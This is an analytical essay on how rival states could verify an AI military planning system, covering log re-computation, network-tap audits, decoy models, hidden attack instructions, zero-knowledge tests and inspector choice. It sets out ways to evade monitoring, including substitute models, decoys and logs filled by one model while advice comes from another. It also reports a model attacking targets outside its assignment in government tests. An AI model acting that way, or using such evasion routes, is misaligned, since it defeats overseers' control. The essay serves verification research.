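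Inspectors could work faster by comparing activations instead of words. With compressed activations, Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect the compressed copy. *TOPLOC* (2025), an earlier method of this kind, detected every change of model, instructions or precision in its own experiments. However, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that matching activations show only that a text is consistent with a model, not that the model wrote it. DiFR's recorded seed is better evidence of that, so inspectors would benefit from using both methods.

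Inspectors may not need a tolerance at all. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing records. If State B logs the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together, inspectors can usually reproduce every digit. A record then either matches exactly or fails, and inspectors can use the rounding errors to identify the equipment. Cankaya reproduced the results of four kinds of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors.

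Karvonen and colleagues were more pessimistic and expected inspectors would still need statistics when providers use varied equipment. Cankaya's result weakens that view for a single declared data centre, but he tested the full imitation on a model with only 4 billion weights, and it doesn't yet cover the "mixture-of-experts" design that most leading models use. State B could instead switch to whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result whatever order the numbers are added in. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical outputs across different kinds of processor, although its version of one small model chose a different token from the original at 3 of 512 positions. The two states would therefore have to test the converted model separately.

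### Whether the log is the real log

Re-computation can prove that the declared model would have given the logged answers, but not that anyone used them. *FlashProve-Next* acknowledges the same limit in its own proofs, but argues that a provider would save nothing by producing a valid record after the fact, because doing so costs at least as much as honest work. That argument doesn't apply to State B, which isn't trying to save money. It could run the declared model to fill the log and take its advice from another model.

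*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make it harder to use a hidden model. Network taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would hash all the traffic, and State A would keep the timestamped hashes. Later it could choose a hash and require State B to produce the matching data at a secure facility. State B could confirm that only hashes reached State A, because a passive optical splitter would give it a copy of everything sent to State A. If the general staff used a hidden model in the data centre, its answers would have to leave through a tapped cable, and State B would have to account for them.

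This is still only a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It also depends on guards to make sure there is no untapped cable or transmitter, and it can't cover a model running elsewhere.

Tools and staff are harder to check than the model. Re-computation could confirm that the planning system queried a logistics program for a list of fuel depots, but not what the program did next. State A would need separate records from the program to check that. If an officer overruled the system by telephone, even a perfect log would not include the officer's decision.

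### The decision that sampling misses

Inspectors can look for a substitute model by checking randomly sampled decisions, much as they sample segments of a training run. With 300 checks, they have about a 95 percent chance of catching a substitute that handles 1 percent of decisions, but only a 3 percent chance if it handles one decision in 10,000.

More checks would help if the substitute were in regular use. Cankaya calculates that if 0.1 percent of records were false, 3,200 checks would catch at least one about 96 percent of the time, however many records there were. Tens to hundreds of ordinary server processors could do the work. About 30,000 checks would give similar odds if one record in 10,000 were false.

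But State B may need the substitute only once, perhaps to order preparations for an attack. If the substitute makes one of the planning system's 10,000 decisions in a year, inspectors would have to re-compute 9,500 records to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Cankaya designed his method for an adversary who cheats only when the risk of detection is low, but a government about to start a war might not care whether auditors discover the substitution a month later.

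State A could therefore check every record from certain periods, such as days when forces were on alert. This may be practical because an inspector can process a finished answer all at once. Karvonen and colleagues say that this often processes tokens three to five times as fast as writing the answer did. Speed would matter more than the amount of computation, because if State B took a week to deliver the records, the attack could be over before anyone examined them.

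### What a decoy does to the value of a clean result

Suppose State A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that State B's planning system has a hidden instruction to help with a first strike. Inspectors have a test that flags 60 percent of systems with such an instruction and wrongly flags 5 percent of those without one.

Among 1,000 states in State B's position, 300 would have a system with the hidden instruction, and the test would miss 120 of those systems. It would also clear 665 of the 700 systems without the instruction. Of the 785 clean results, 120 would be wrong, so a clean result lowers State A's estimate of the chance that State B's system has the instruction from 30 to about 15 percent.

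Now suppose half of the 300 cheaters show a decoy. The decoy has no hidden instruction, so the test clears it as often as it clears an innocent system, 95 percent of the time. The cheaters get about 203 clean results, 60 without decoys and 143 with them. State A's estimate falls only to 23 percent. If every cheater shows a decoy, the test can't distinguish cheaters from innocent states, and the estimate stays at 30 percent.

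In general, if a share *d* of cheaters show decoys, the chance of a hidden instruction after a clean result is

0.3 × (0.4 + 0.55*d*) ÷ [0.3 × (0.4 + 0.55*d*) + 0.665].

Decoys also make a positive result less convincing, because more of the flagged systems are innocent ones that were unlucky:

| Share of cheaters who show decoys | Chance of a hidden instruction after a clean result | Chance after a flagged result |
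|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 84% |
| Half | 23% | 74% |
| All | 30% | 30% |

A better test of the model would not solve this. Suppose a test never missed a hidden instruction in the inspected system, but half of all cheaters showed inspectors a decoy. A clean result would still leave an 18 percent chance that the system in use had a hidden instruction, which is higher than the 15 percent left by the mediocre test when nobody uses decoys. State A might therefore gain more from confirming which model is in use than from months of further questioning.

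That confirmation doesn't have to be perfect. A cheater who shows the real system escapes the original test 40 percent of the time, while one who shows a decoy escapes 95 percent of the time. If a separate check exposed 58 percent of decoys, a cheater would escape about equally often either way (0.42 × 95 percent is about 40 percent). If the check exposed more decoys than that, State B would do better to show the real system and hope the test missed the instruction.

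All these figures depend on State A's guesses, including its guess about *d*. State A would be prudent to assume that *d* is high, because a government that had a capable intelligence service and was willing to hide an attack plan from inspectors would probably not hand over the system containing the plan.

### Asking the people who know

Baker and colleagues propose three personnel-based layers that, unlike hashes, attestation and re-computation, do not depend on machines or records that State B provides. These layers rely on how hard it is to keep a large group silent, and they need little new technology.

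A whistleblower programme would let State B's staff report violations in confidence. Email and telephones would not be safe, because State B could monitor them. Baker and colleagues suggest that State B regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that State A has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of their visit. The two states would agree in advance on what employees may disclose. State A could offer money or asylum, but it should reward only allegations that it can confirm independently, since rewards also encourage false ones.

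Interviews could produce evidence even from people who don't intend to reveal anything. An inspector might ask a planning officer to read the declared instructions on a supervised computer and say whether they match what the officer sees at work. The officer could lie, but the lie would have to match what colleagues told inspectors in separate interviews. Technicians who load the model onto the working machines could answer similar questions.

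The remaining layer, intelligence work such as recruiting agents and intercepting messages, is the only one that State B doesn't have to agree to. In nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency has learned of many violations from national intelligence agencies.

Building a large model involves many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A decoy might involve far fewer, because a handful of engineers could maintain the second version, and State B could choose people it trusted and keep them under surveillance. The group could shrink further as AI takes over more engineering work. Baker and colleagues admit they don't know how well these layers would work against a government that put serious effort into secrecy.

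### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme, something much larger than a planning system, for almost two decades. The Biological Weapons Convention, which it signed in 1972, banned the development and production of these weapons but provided for no routine inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), a U.S. House of Representatives record of expert testimony, describes 40 to 50 facilities that worked on them after 1972. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Alibek, its former first deputy chief, recalls it in his memoir *Biohazard* as the state pharmaceutical agency, whose main job was to develop and produce weapons from viruses, toxins and bacteria.

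One outward sign came in 1979, when anthrax killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while Western experts suspected a laboratory leak. The experts were right, as The Guardian (2001) later reported, but their suspicion did not prove what the laboratory was for.

Much better evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four main institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989. The Spectator (1993), which published his first interview, says he gave British intelligence disturbing details of experiments under Mikhail Gorbachev. Officials treated his account with caution at first because few people in the West knew who he was. It still enabled the British prime minister, John Major, to confront Gorbachev in 1991, and a second well-placed defector later confirmed it.

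The Soviet deception continued after it was exposed. Internal documents published by the National Security Archive (2010) show that Soviet officials decided to continue the concealment after Pasechnik had left. *Planning a Plague*, a weak source because it is an anonymous repost of a press article, describes a visit by American and British experts to four facilities in early 1991. The Soviet side kept up the cover story even though the visitors found telling evidence such as aerosol chambers. According to the article, Western governments avoided accusing the Soviet Union publicly because they needed Gorbachev for other negotiations.

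Russia admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme under Boris Yeltsin and agreed in 1992 to let American and British experts visit. By April 1994, according to Hansard (1994), they had seen five sites, none of them military. Russia later went back to denying that an offensive programme had existed (Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*).

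Pasechnik could explain what his institute was trying to make, which no visitor could learn from a fermenter or a test chamber. An engineer who had worked on State B's second model could do the same. But even senior staff at Biopreparat were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions, so a defector who knew a great deal about a weapon might still know little about when leaders meant to use it.

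The case also suggests that State A should infer little from silence. Suppose it again starts with a 30 percent chance that State B is cheating, and that every cheater shows a decoy, so testing the model is useless. If a cheating state had a 30 percent chance each year of producing a credible witness, and an honest state never produced one, a year of silence would lower State A's estimate to 23 percent. The Soviet programme produced its first major defector after about 17 years, which is roughly a 6 percent chance each year. At that rate, a year of silence would lower the estimate only to 29 percent, and State B's secret would involve far fewer people than the Soviet programme did.

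## Inspecting without giving away secrets

State A could ask for more access, including to the weights and the full logs, and for long interviews with the planning staff. This could settle many of its doubts, but State B might refuse even if it had nothing to hide. Iraq, for example, had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed international inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security.

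In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that Saddam had good reason to fear the inspections. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. A search thorough enough to rule out hidden weapons would also have shown how his guards protected him. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

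### Why an innocent state might refuse

Coe and Vaynman argue that any arms control deal faces a transparency-security trade-off. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or out-arm its rival. When no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the states can't make a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

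Their model shows how much monitoring the first requirement demands. Suppose State B can secretly prepare an attack at a cost *c*, and the preparation has a chance *q* of succeeding in each period. Success becomes obvious at once, and State A detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability *t*. Let *R* be the largest reward that State A can afford to offer for keeping the deal, and *G* what State B would gain from success compared with being caught and punished. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, State B keeps the deal if

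[*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)] × *R* ≥ *qG* − *c*.

The left side is the reward State B would expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. If *R* is 3, *G* is 10, *c* is 0.5 and *q* is 20 percent, State A needs at least a 38 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If AI speeds up the preparation so that *q* rises to 30 percent, and nothing else changes, State A needs a 76 percent chance. If any inspection with more than a 60 percent chance of detection would reveal so much that State A would prefer to attack, the two states could make a deal when *q* is 20 percent but not when it is 30 percent.

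How severe the trade-off is depends largely on which other secrets are kept in the same place. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies could watch a battleship under construction for years. They did not limit armies or air forces. Those limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have exposed how little it had in store, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

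Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The later INF proposal gave inspectors access to one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

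Arms control faces obstacles besides secrecy, and Coe and Vaynman's cases don't show how often secrecy is the decisive one. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can lead rivals to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

One of the theory's assumptions also fails for AI. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can always prove its compliance by opening up enough, as Iraq could have done by letting inspectors watch every possible site. State B could give up its secrets by handing over its weights, logs and training data, and still be unable to prove that the planning system has no hidden trigger.

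### What the planning system would reveal

State B would first risk giving away the system's abilities. If State A had the weights, it could run the system itself. Without them, it could still train its own model on the system's answers and reproduce some of its skill. At 500 tokens an answer, the 216,000 test runs suggested earlier would produce 108 million tokens of transcripts, enough for a fine-tuning job like the five-hour one on a single server.

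Even using a model is already a sensitive matter between states. In 2026 the United States complained about Chinese copying of American models, and in June a suspension cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. Inspectors would need much more access than ordinary customers have.

Access would also reveal the system's weaknesses. State A could search its copy for inputs that mislead the system, such as a pattern of radio traffic that makes an invasion look like an exercise. It could also test its moves on the copy to learn what advice State B's leaders would get in response. The inspection could therefore help State A carry out a surprise attack, even though it was meant to prevent one by State B.

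The third risk is that inspection could reveal State B's plans and minimum terms. The system's instructions might contain war plans or list the losses the government would accept. Even if they didn't, inspectors could ask the system to advise State B's negotiators on the worst offer they should take. In Fearon's $100 game, where war is worth $30 to each side, a state that knew its rival would settle for $31 could demand the other $69. If the two would otherwise have split the money evenly, the rival would lose $19 because of the disclosure. The disclosure would also make war less likely, because neither side would demand too much by mistake. State B may therefore be least willing to reveal the information that would most reduce the risk of war.

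### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since a measurement that proves a warhead is genuine could also reveal its design. Princeton Alumni Weekly reported in 2014 that, partly for this reason, arms negotiators had not yet addressed how to verify warheads.

The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows only whether the object passed. Both states have to trust the same electronics. The warhead's owner fears that the device will store or transmit the measurement, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show a pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston warn in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make inspection systems much more complex and hard to certify.

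*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) proposes a test that never records the secret. It compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each object into an array of detectors, which are small vials where neutrons leave countable bubbles.

Before the test, the owner secretly preloads the detectors with bubbles. Suppose the agreed total is 5,000, and 1,000 neutrons would reach one detector through a genuine warhead. The owner preloads that detector with 4,000 bubbles, so the inspector counts 5,000 after the exposure. If 3,000 neutrons would reach another detector, the owner preloads it with 2,000 bubbles, and the count is again 5,000. The inspector sees the same total everywhere, apart from random variation, and learns nothing about the design.

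A dishonest owner might try to pass off a fake by adjusting the preload. If the fake let 1,500 neutrons through to the first detector, a preload of 3,500 bubbles would hide the difference. But the inspector decides at random which array goes behind which object, so half the time the adjusted array would end up behind the reference warhead. The reference warhead would then show 4,500 bubbles and the fake 5,500. The inspector's confidence is 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five, according to slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015).

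The detectors contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. The inspector still has to trust the reference warhead and the neutron source. The owner has to load the detectors correctly, because any mismatch leaves a partial image of the secret. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* reports simulations in which the test was good at telling altered objects from genuine ones and revealed nothing about the genuine ones. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* describes a later experiment that compared physical objects without exposing their design.

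The equivalent comparison is easy for AI, because hashes show whether two sets of weights are identical. But the warhead test uses a genuine warhead as its reference, and State A has no such reference for a peaceful model, so it has to test what State B's model does.

### Agreed tests that return only pass or fail

The two states could run that test inside an information barrier. State B would commit to its weights and instructions with a hash, and State A would likewise commit to 1,000 test crises. A program both states had agreed on would then give the system the crises, grade its answers and report a pass if it never drafted a first strike. State A would not see the answers, and the questions could be hidden from State B because they would reveal what State A fears.

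The program should report one result for the whole set of questions. If State A could choose each question after seeing the previous result, ten yes-or-no results would be enough to identify a number between 1 and 1,000, such as the number of lost aircraft at which the system recommends surrender. State A could also extract secrets through the grading, for example by writing a rule that fails any answer mentioning a certain base. State B would therefore have to approve the grading rules, which would give it a chance to train the system to satisfy them.

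If State B's AI system failed the test and State A received only the result, without a transcript, State B could blame the grader. The states would have to agree beforehand on what to disclose after a failure. They might show one answer, with place names removed, to two officials from each side.

With the zero-knowledge proofs that Liang and colleagues propose, State B could run the model on its own chips and prove the score. At their estimated speed, a test of 1,000 crises of 512 tokens each would take about 36 hours to prove. State A would have to trust the mathematics and its own checking computer, but not State B's hardware. This works for short multiple-choice tests. A war game in which the system reads hundreds of pages and uses other software would take far more computation to prove, so for now somebody's computer has to run it without cryptographic protection.

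### Chips that both states would have to trust

Confidential computing would use a protected area inside a chip as the information barrier. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes how this builds on attestation. The chip first proves that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. It then creates the protected area and proves which code is running there. State B could send in encrypted weights, State A could send in encrypted questions, and only the agreed program would decrypt them.

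Both states would have to trust the chip's designer, its factory and everyone who had handled it since. A cloud customer and provider may both be willing to trust an American chipmaker, but rival states probably would not, because the chipmaker's government could demand its keys or order it to build in a hidden flaw. Existing protections are also weak against physical attack, so State A might steal State B's weights if the machine were in State A's building, and State B might falsify the result if it housed the machine instead. Even if the protections held, the size and timing of the encrypted traffic could reveal something about the work.

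Inspecting the chips would not remove this distrust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in its silicon. The sabotage was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. According to the same paper, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

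Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which relies more on the building for security. Both states would verify the site and its equipment before either brought any secrets there. State B would then deliver its weights and records, State A would deliver its tests, and only the agreed result would leave. Neither state would have the machines to itself, which would make physical attacks harder, and the chips would need no connection to the outside world.

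Both states would still depend on the same chips, but a flawed chip could do less harm in a sealed building than in an ordinary one. It could falsify a result, but it could not send the weights out without a cable, a transmitter or a person to carry them. Information could still leak through the result itself, the staff's memories, and any signal that escapes the building. State B would also have to let its most valuable file leave its territory, or at least its sole control, and both states' secrets would be in one place that other intelligence services would want to enter.

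### The Glass Perimeter

Cankaya's 2026 design, nicknamed the Glass Perimeter, needs no shared chips. State B's secrets stay in its own data centre, and each state brings a computer that it trusts. The name comes from the optical fibres that connect the two sides.

During normal work, network taps send State A hashes of the traffic, while State B keeps the readable data. State A can later pick a hash at random and ask for an audit, which goes through these steps:

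1. The request enters a sealed room in State B's data centre through a one-way fibre.
2. State B supplies the matching data, the model and the settings needed to repeat the work.
3. Each state's computer separately checks the data against the hash, repeats the work and tests whether it complied with the rules.
4. The computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
5. The verdict leaves through a fibre that splits the light, so both states see exactly the same message.

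State A's computer might try to hide information in that message, for instance by slightly changing its timing. State B therefore receives the light, converts it into an electrical signal and sends it out again as new light on its own schedule. To prevent State B from altering the verdict at this point, another splitter returns a copy to State A's computer.

Neither state has to trust the other's computer. Both have to trust the splitters, one-way links and walls, but these are much easier to inspect than a processor. The simplest splitter, for example, is two strands of glass fused together.

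Some information would still leak. State A could program its computer to disagree on purpose if the records mentioned, say, a blockade of a particular port. No verdict would then leave the room, and State A would learn from this that the records mentioned the blockade. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one leaked bit and proposes that the states agree on a maximum number of faults, after which they investigate.

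State A's computer would also have a readable copy of State B's weights in its memory, so it must be wiped or destroyed before it leaves the room. Cankaya's defences include sensors for radio and sound, memory wiping, and guards from different backgrounds who watch one another. State B would have to keep its readable records, or be able to recreate them, for as long as State A could ask for an audit. A defence ministry's records would include its officers' questions, which would make them a valuable target for spies.

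The design is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to find its mistakes. He wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The draft leaves out how to install everything securely and what the states should do when an audit fails for no obvious reason. The design still seems the most promising of these for two states that can't agree on a chip, because it replaces an unsolved problem in chip inspection with more familiar ones, such as guarding a room.

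### The case for publishing the research

Some researchers think states should keep far fewer secrets to begin with. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, recommends a deal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would slow AI development and delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Its supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, favours "total research transparency", under which developers would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, and anyone could pay to run tests on partly trained models.

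The weights would stay secret, partly by limiting all data leaving the research sites to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a file the size of Llama 3.1-405B's weights would take more than nine days to leave, even if it used the entire connection. A public database would keep a copy of everything that left. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explains that customers' conversations would remain private.

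The main argument for this openness is that outsiders could find mistakes in a developer's safety claims. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, describes the more restricted access METR has had. METR had to justify each question to companies in advance, so it was unlikely to discover problems it had not already thought of. Companies could then remove information from their answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the full material. Under total transparency, rival developers could also examine the work, and a company would find it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a system that an army relied on.

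Secret projects would benefit from the published algorithms, but according to the plan, most of these would leak anyway, because researchers can remember an idea and take it home. By the plan's estimates, 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47 percent if researchers worked inside a guarded site but could leave, and 14 percent if they could neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside. These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. If they are about right, a guarded site that researchers could leave would prevent only a fifth of all progress from leaking. The plan would instead limit the development of new algorithms, so that there would be less to leak.

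That reply is weaker if a hidden project could use the published methods to catch up. Kokotajlo argues that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. But *Additional research for Plan A* says the team disagreed about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain about them.

Another objection is that those in the lead would lose the most. The METR researcher concedes that the plan would nearly wipe out the value of companies' private research and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The researcher expects a more limited system of outside audits instead. Kokotajlo's team estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A.

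The plan would answer only some of State A's questions about State B. State A could study how State B trained the planning model and run its own experiments on earlier versions. It would not learn the defence ministry's instructions or what the general staff had asked, which are the secrets State B has most reason to protect. Publishing the research could still make inspection easier. Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off is milder when a site holds fewer other secrets, and State B would no longer have to hide from inspectors the training methods it had already published.

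## Choosing who inspects

Even with a sealed room and a good test, someone has to choose which records to open, judge ambiguous answers and report any cheating by State B. State A could send its own officials. The two states could also appoint an international agency, a neutral country, an outside evaluator (a private firm or a government testing institute), or an AI system that both accept.

| Inspector | Competence | Access State B might grant | Who might learn its secrets | Who might capture the inspector | After a reported violation |
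|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | High | The least | Its rival, directly | Nobody, but State A may have its own motives | State A is convinced, others may not be |
| International agency | Depends on experts from member states | Whatever the treaty lists | Members' intelligence services | Powerful members | A board of states votes on it |
| Neutral state | Usually limited in advanced AI | More than a rival would get | Anyone who spies on the neutral state | Whoever can threaten its trade or security | Credible abroad, if the neutral state dares to report it |
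| Outside evaluator | High | Whatever the owner permits | Its home government or other clients | Whoever pays or licenses it | The owner or home government may hear first |
| Shared AI system | Depends on the model | Possibly everything | Nobody, if only the verdict gets out | Whoever trained it | Both states get a verdict, but no witness |

The choice of inspector matters most when the inspector reports a violation. The earlier test flags 60 percent of systems with a hidden attack instruction and 5 percent of those without one. Suppose an ally of State A initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that State B's system contains such an instruction. If the ally fully trusts the inspector, a reported violation raises its estimate to 84 percent. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the inspector would accuse State B whatever the test showed, the same report raises its estimate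 to only 55 percent.

The suspicion that State B controls the inspector weakens a clean result much less than the suspicion of invented charges weakens an accusation. If there is a one-in-five chance that State B controls the inspector and can guarantee a clean result, a clean result leaves a 19 percent chance of a hidden instruction, compared with 15 percent for an honest inspector. Honest inspectors rarely accuse innocent states, so even a small risk of invented charges would account for most false accusations. State A's own officials are therefore the best choice for convincing State A, but a poor choice if State A needs other countries to help it punish a violation.

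### UNSCOM, the IAEA and the Trilateral Initiative

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts, and some also gave it intelligence, which helped make it effective. Its inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

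UNSCOM's dependence on member states also let one of them use the commission for its own purposes. UNSCOM intercepted the communications of Iraqi security services, which also protected Saddam Hussein, to learn how Iraq was hiding material. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's access to spy on Iraq. Iraq had already stopped cooperating, so the reports did not end the inspections by themselves, but they supported what Iraq had alleged for years. The Security Council later replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees.

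An AI inspectorate would find it hard to copy that reform. Most people who can audit an advanced model work for a handful of companies and governments, and many of those have a stake in the result.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its own inspectors, whose powers come from agreements with each state. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, they check the state's list of nuclear material with measurements, seals and cameras. After inspectors learned how much Iraq had hidden, the agency adopted an additional protocol in 1997. It lets inspectors visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. But states choose whether to accept the protocol, and they can reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

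The agency cannot punish anyone. If its inspectors find a problem, a board of 35 states decides whether to refer it to the Security Council. In 1993 North Korea refused an inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board referred the case, and the Council urged North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. If State B were a permanent member of the Council, it could veto any penalty.

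States with nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections only of material they volunteer, so the agency has little experience with active military systems. It came closest in the Trilateral Initiative, a project with the United States and Russia from 1996 to 2002. Under this plan, IAEA inspectors would have checked plutonium from dismantled warheads while its shape or composition was still secret. An information barrier would have hidden the detectors' measurements and shown inspectors only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium and whether it held more than a set amount.

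The barrier also mattered because many IAEA inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help such countries build them. The partners developed prototypes and a draft agreement, but neither government used the system on its stocks. The project suggests that an international agency could check secret objects without hiring people whom both states trust with the secrets, if the questions are narrow enough. For State B, whether the weights match the declared hash is a narrow enough question, but whether the system would help a general start a war is too broad.

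### Neutral countries

Neutral inspectors can be hard to find. The 1953 Korean armistice assigned Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia to watch for new weapons, with each side choosing two of the four countries. The four often split according to which side had chosen them, and their inspections at ports ended in 1956.

A neutral country could still host the data centre, even if it could not provide the experts. Harack and colleagues think hosting would give a country little power over the states that use the centre. Having several centres in different countries would reduce that power further, because no host could demand concessions by threatening to close the only one.

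They also suggest that the inspector could change over time. A third party might inspect first and keep its detailed reports sealed for an agreed period. As the two states became more comfortable, they could shorten the delay and eventually inspect each other directly. State B would probably prefer the early stages, since intermediaries can keep its secrets from State A, while State A would get more reliable information from the later stages.

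### What outside evaluators may see in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute already tests foreign companies' models for the British government. It examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the company's filters against cyber misuse switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Being able to test a model without its filters is valuable, but here an American company gave that access to an allied government.

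In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that these evaluators would have an employee's access to a model during development. They could therefore test whether an unfinished model had reached agreed danger thresholds. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

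Later that month President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor for each company (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

Chinese regulators have legal powers that these American arrangements don't provide. They can examine algorithms, training data and how people labelled that data, and some services need a security assessment before launch. But the rules cover only services offered to the public, so they wouldn't apply to a system built only for a defence ministry. The rules also don't give any independent evaluator a continuing role inside a company.

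None of these arrangements could verify State B's promise to State A, because they cover companies' models and State A is worried about a ministry's instructions, logs and weapons. If State B had built its planning system on a commercial model, an evaluator's report on that model might at most help State A decide what to test.

Embedded evaluators are the most useful pattern for a treaty to follow, because they would watch a system develop and know which questions to ask. State A would want to nominate some of them, but politics makes this difficult even for companies. Zhao points out that Amodei's essay combines slower development with measures to preserve America's lead, including a block on chip sales to China, so Beijing is likely to judge the safety proposal partly by its effect on competition.

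Some companies, including Microsoft and Huawei, have let foreign governments examine sensitive material such as source code in tightly controlled rooms (Harack et al.). Those companies were trying to reassure customers, whereas State B would be opening its planning system to a government it might one day fight.

### Whether people with full access would be enough

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that states could verify limits on AI development without new technology. Under its proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read messages, work logs, code and computing records, but not change them. They could also question employees and examine the hardware.

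The commentary gives two main reasons why this should work. First, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and companies also save logs of their experiments, so inspectors would mainly need permission to read these records. Second, inspectors would learn trade secrets, but rival states can already get many of these by hacking, bribing staff or waiting for researchers to change jobs.

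This argument is persuasive for a ban on large training runs at known companies. Such a run involves thousands of chips and many employees, so an inspector with an office in the building would probably notice it. Inspectors living on site could also catch some of the quick changes that a monthly visit would miss.

The case is much weaker for a defence ministry. War plans do not circulate among employers as training methods do, and the ministry has far more to lose from a leak. AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's warheads, but those inspectors had no right to read the plans for using them.

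Even with full access to the declared staff and logs, inspectors would also miss anyone State B had chosen not to declare. Harack and colleagues expect interviews and whistleblower schemes to work when little is at stake, but in a secret military programme, a government could keep witnesses away from the inspectors or threaten their families. They are more pessimistic than Baker and colleagues, and State B's case seems closer to the one Harack and colleagues have in mind.

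Human inspectors could not find a hidden trigger by reading 10¹¹ weights, but they might be the best judges of whether a person really decides to use force. An inspector in State B's operations room could see an officer approve 40 recommendations in three minutes without opening a map, even though the log would record 40 human decisions.

AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could search the enormous volume of records using the company's own AI agents or outside agents that the inspectors trust. State A would then still depend on an AI system's judgement, and would need to consider who built that system.

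### A model that reads both sides' secrets

An AI model can read a secret, answer one question about it and keep nothing, whereas human inspectors remember what they have seen. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using a capable model as a trusted third party in this way.

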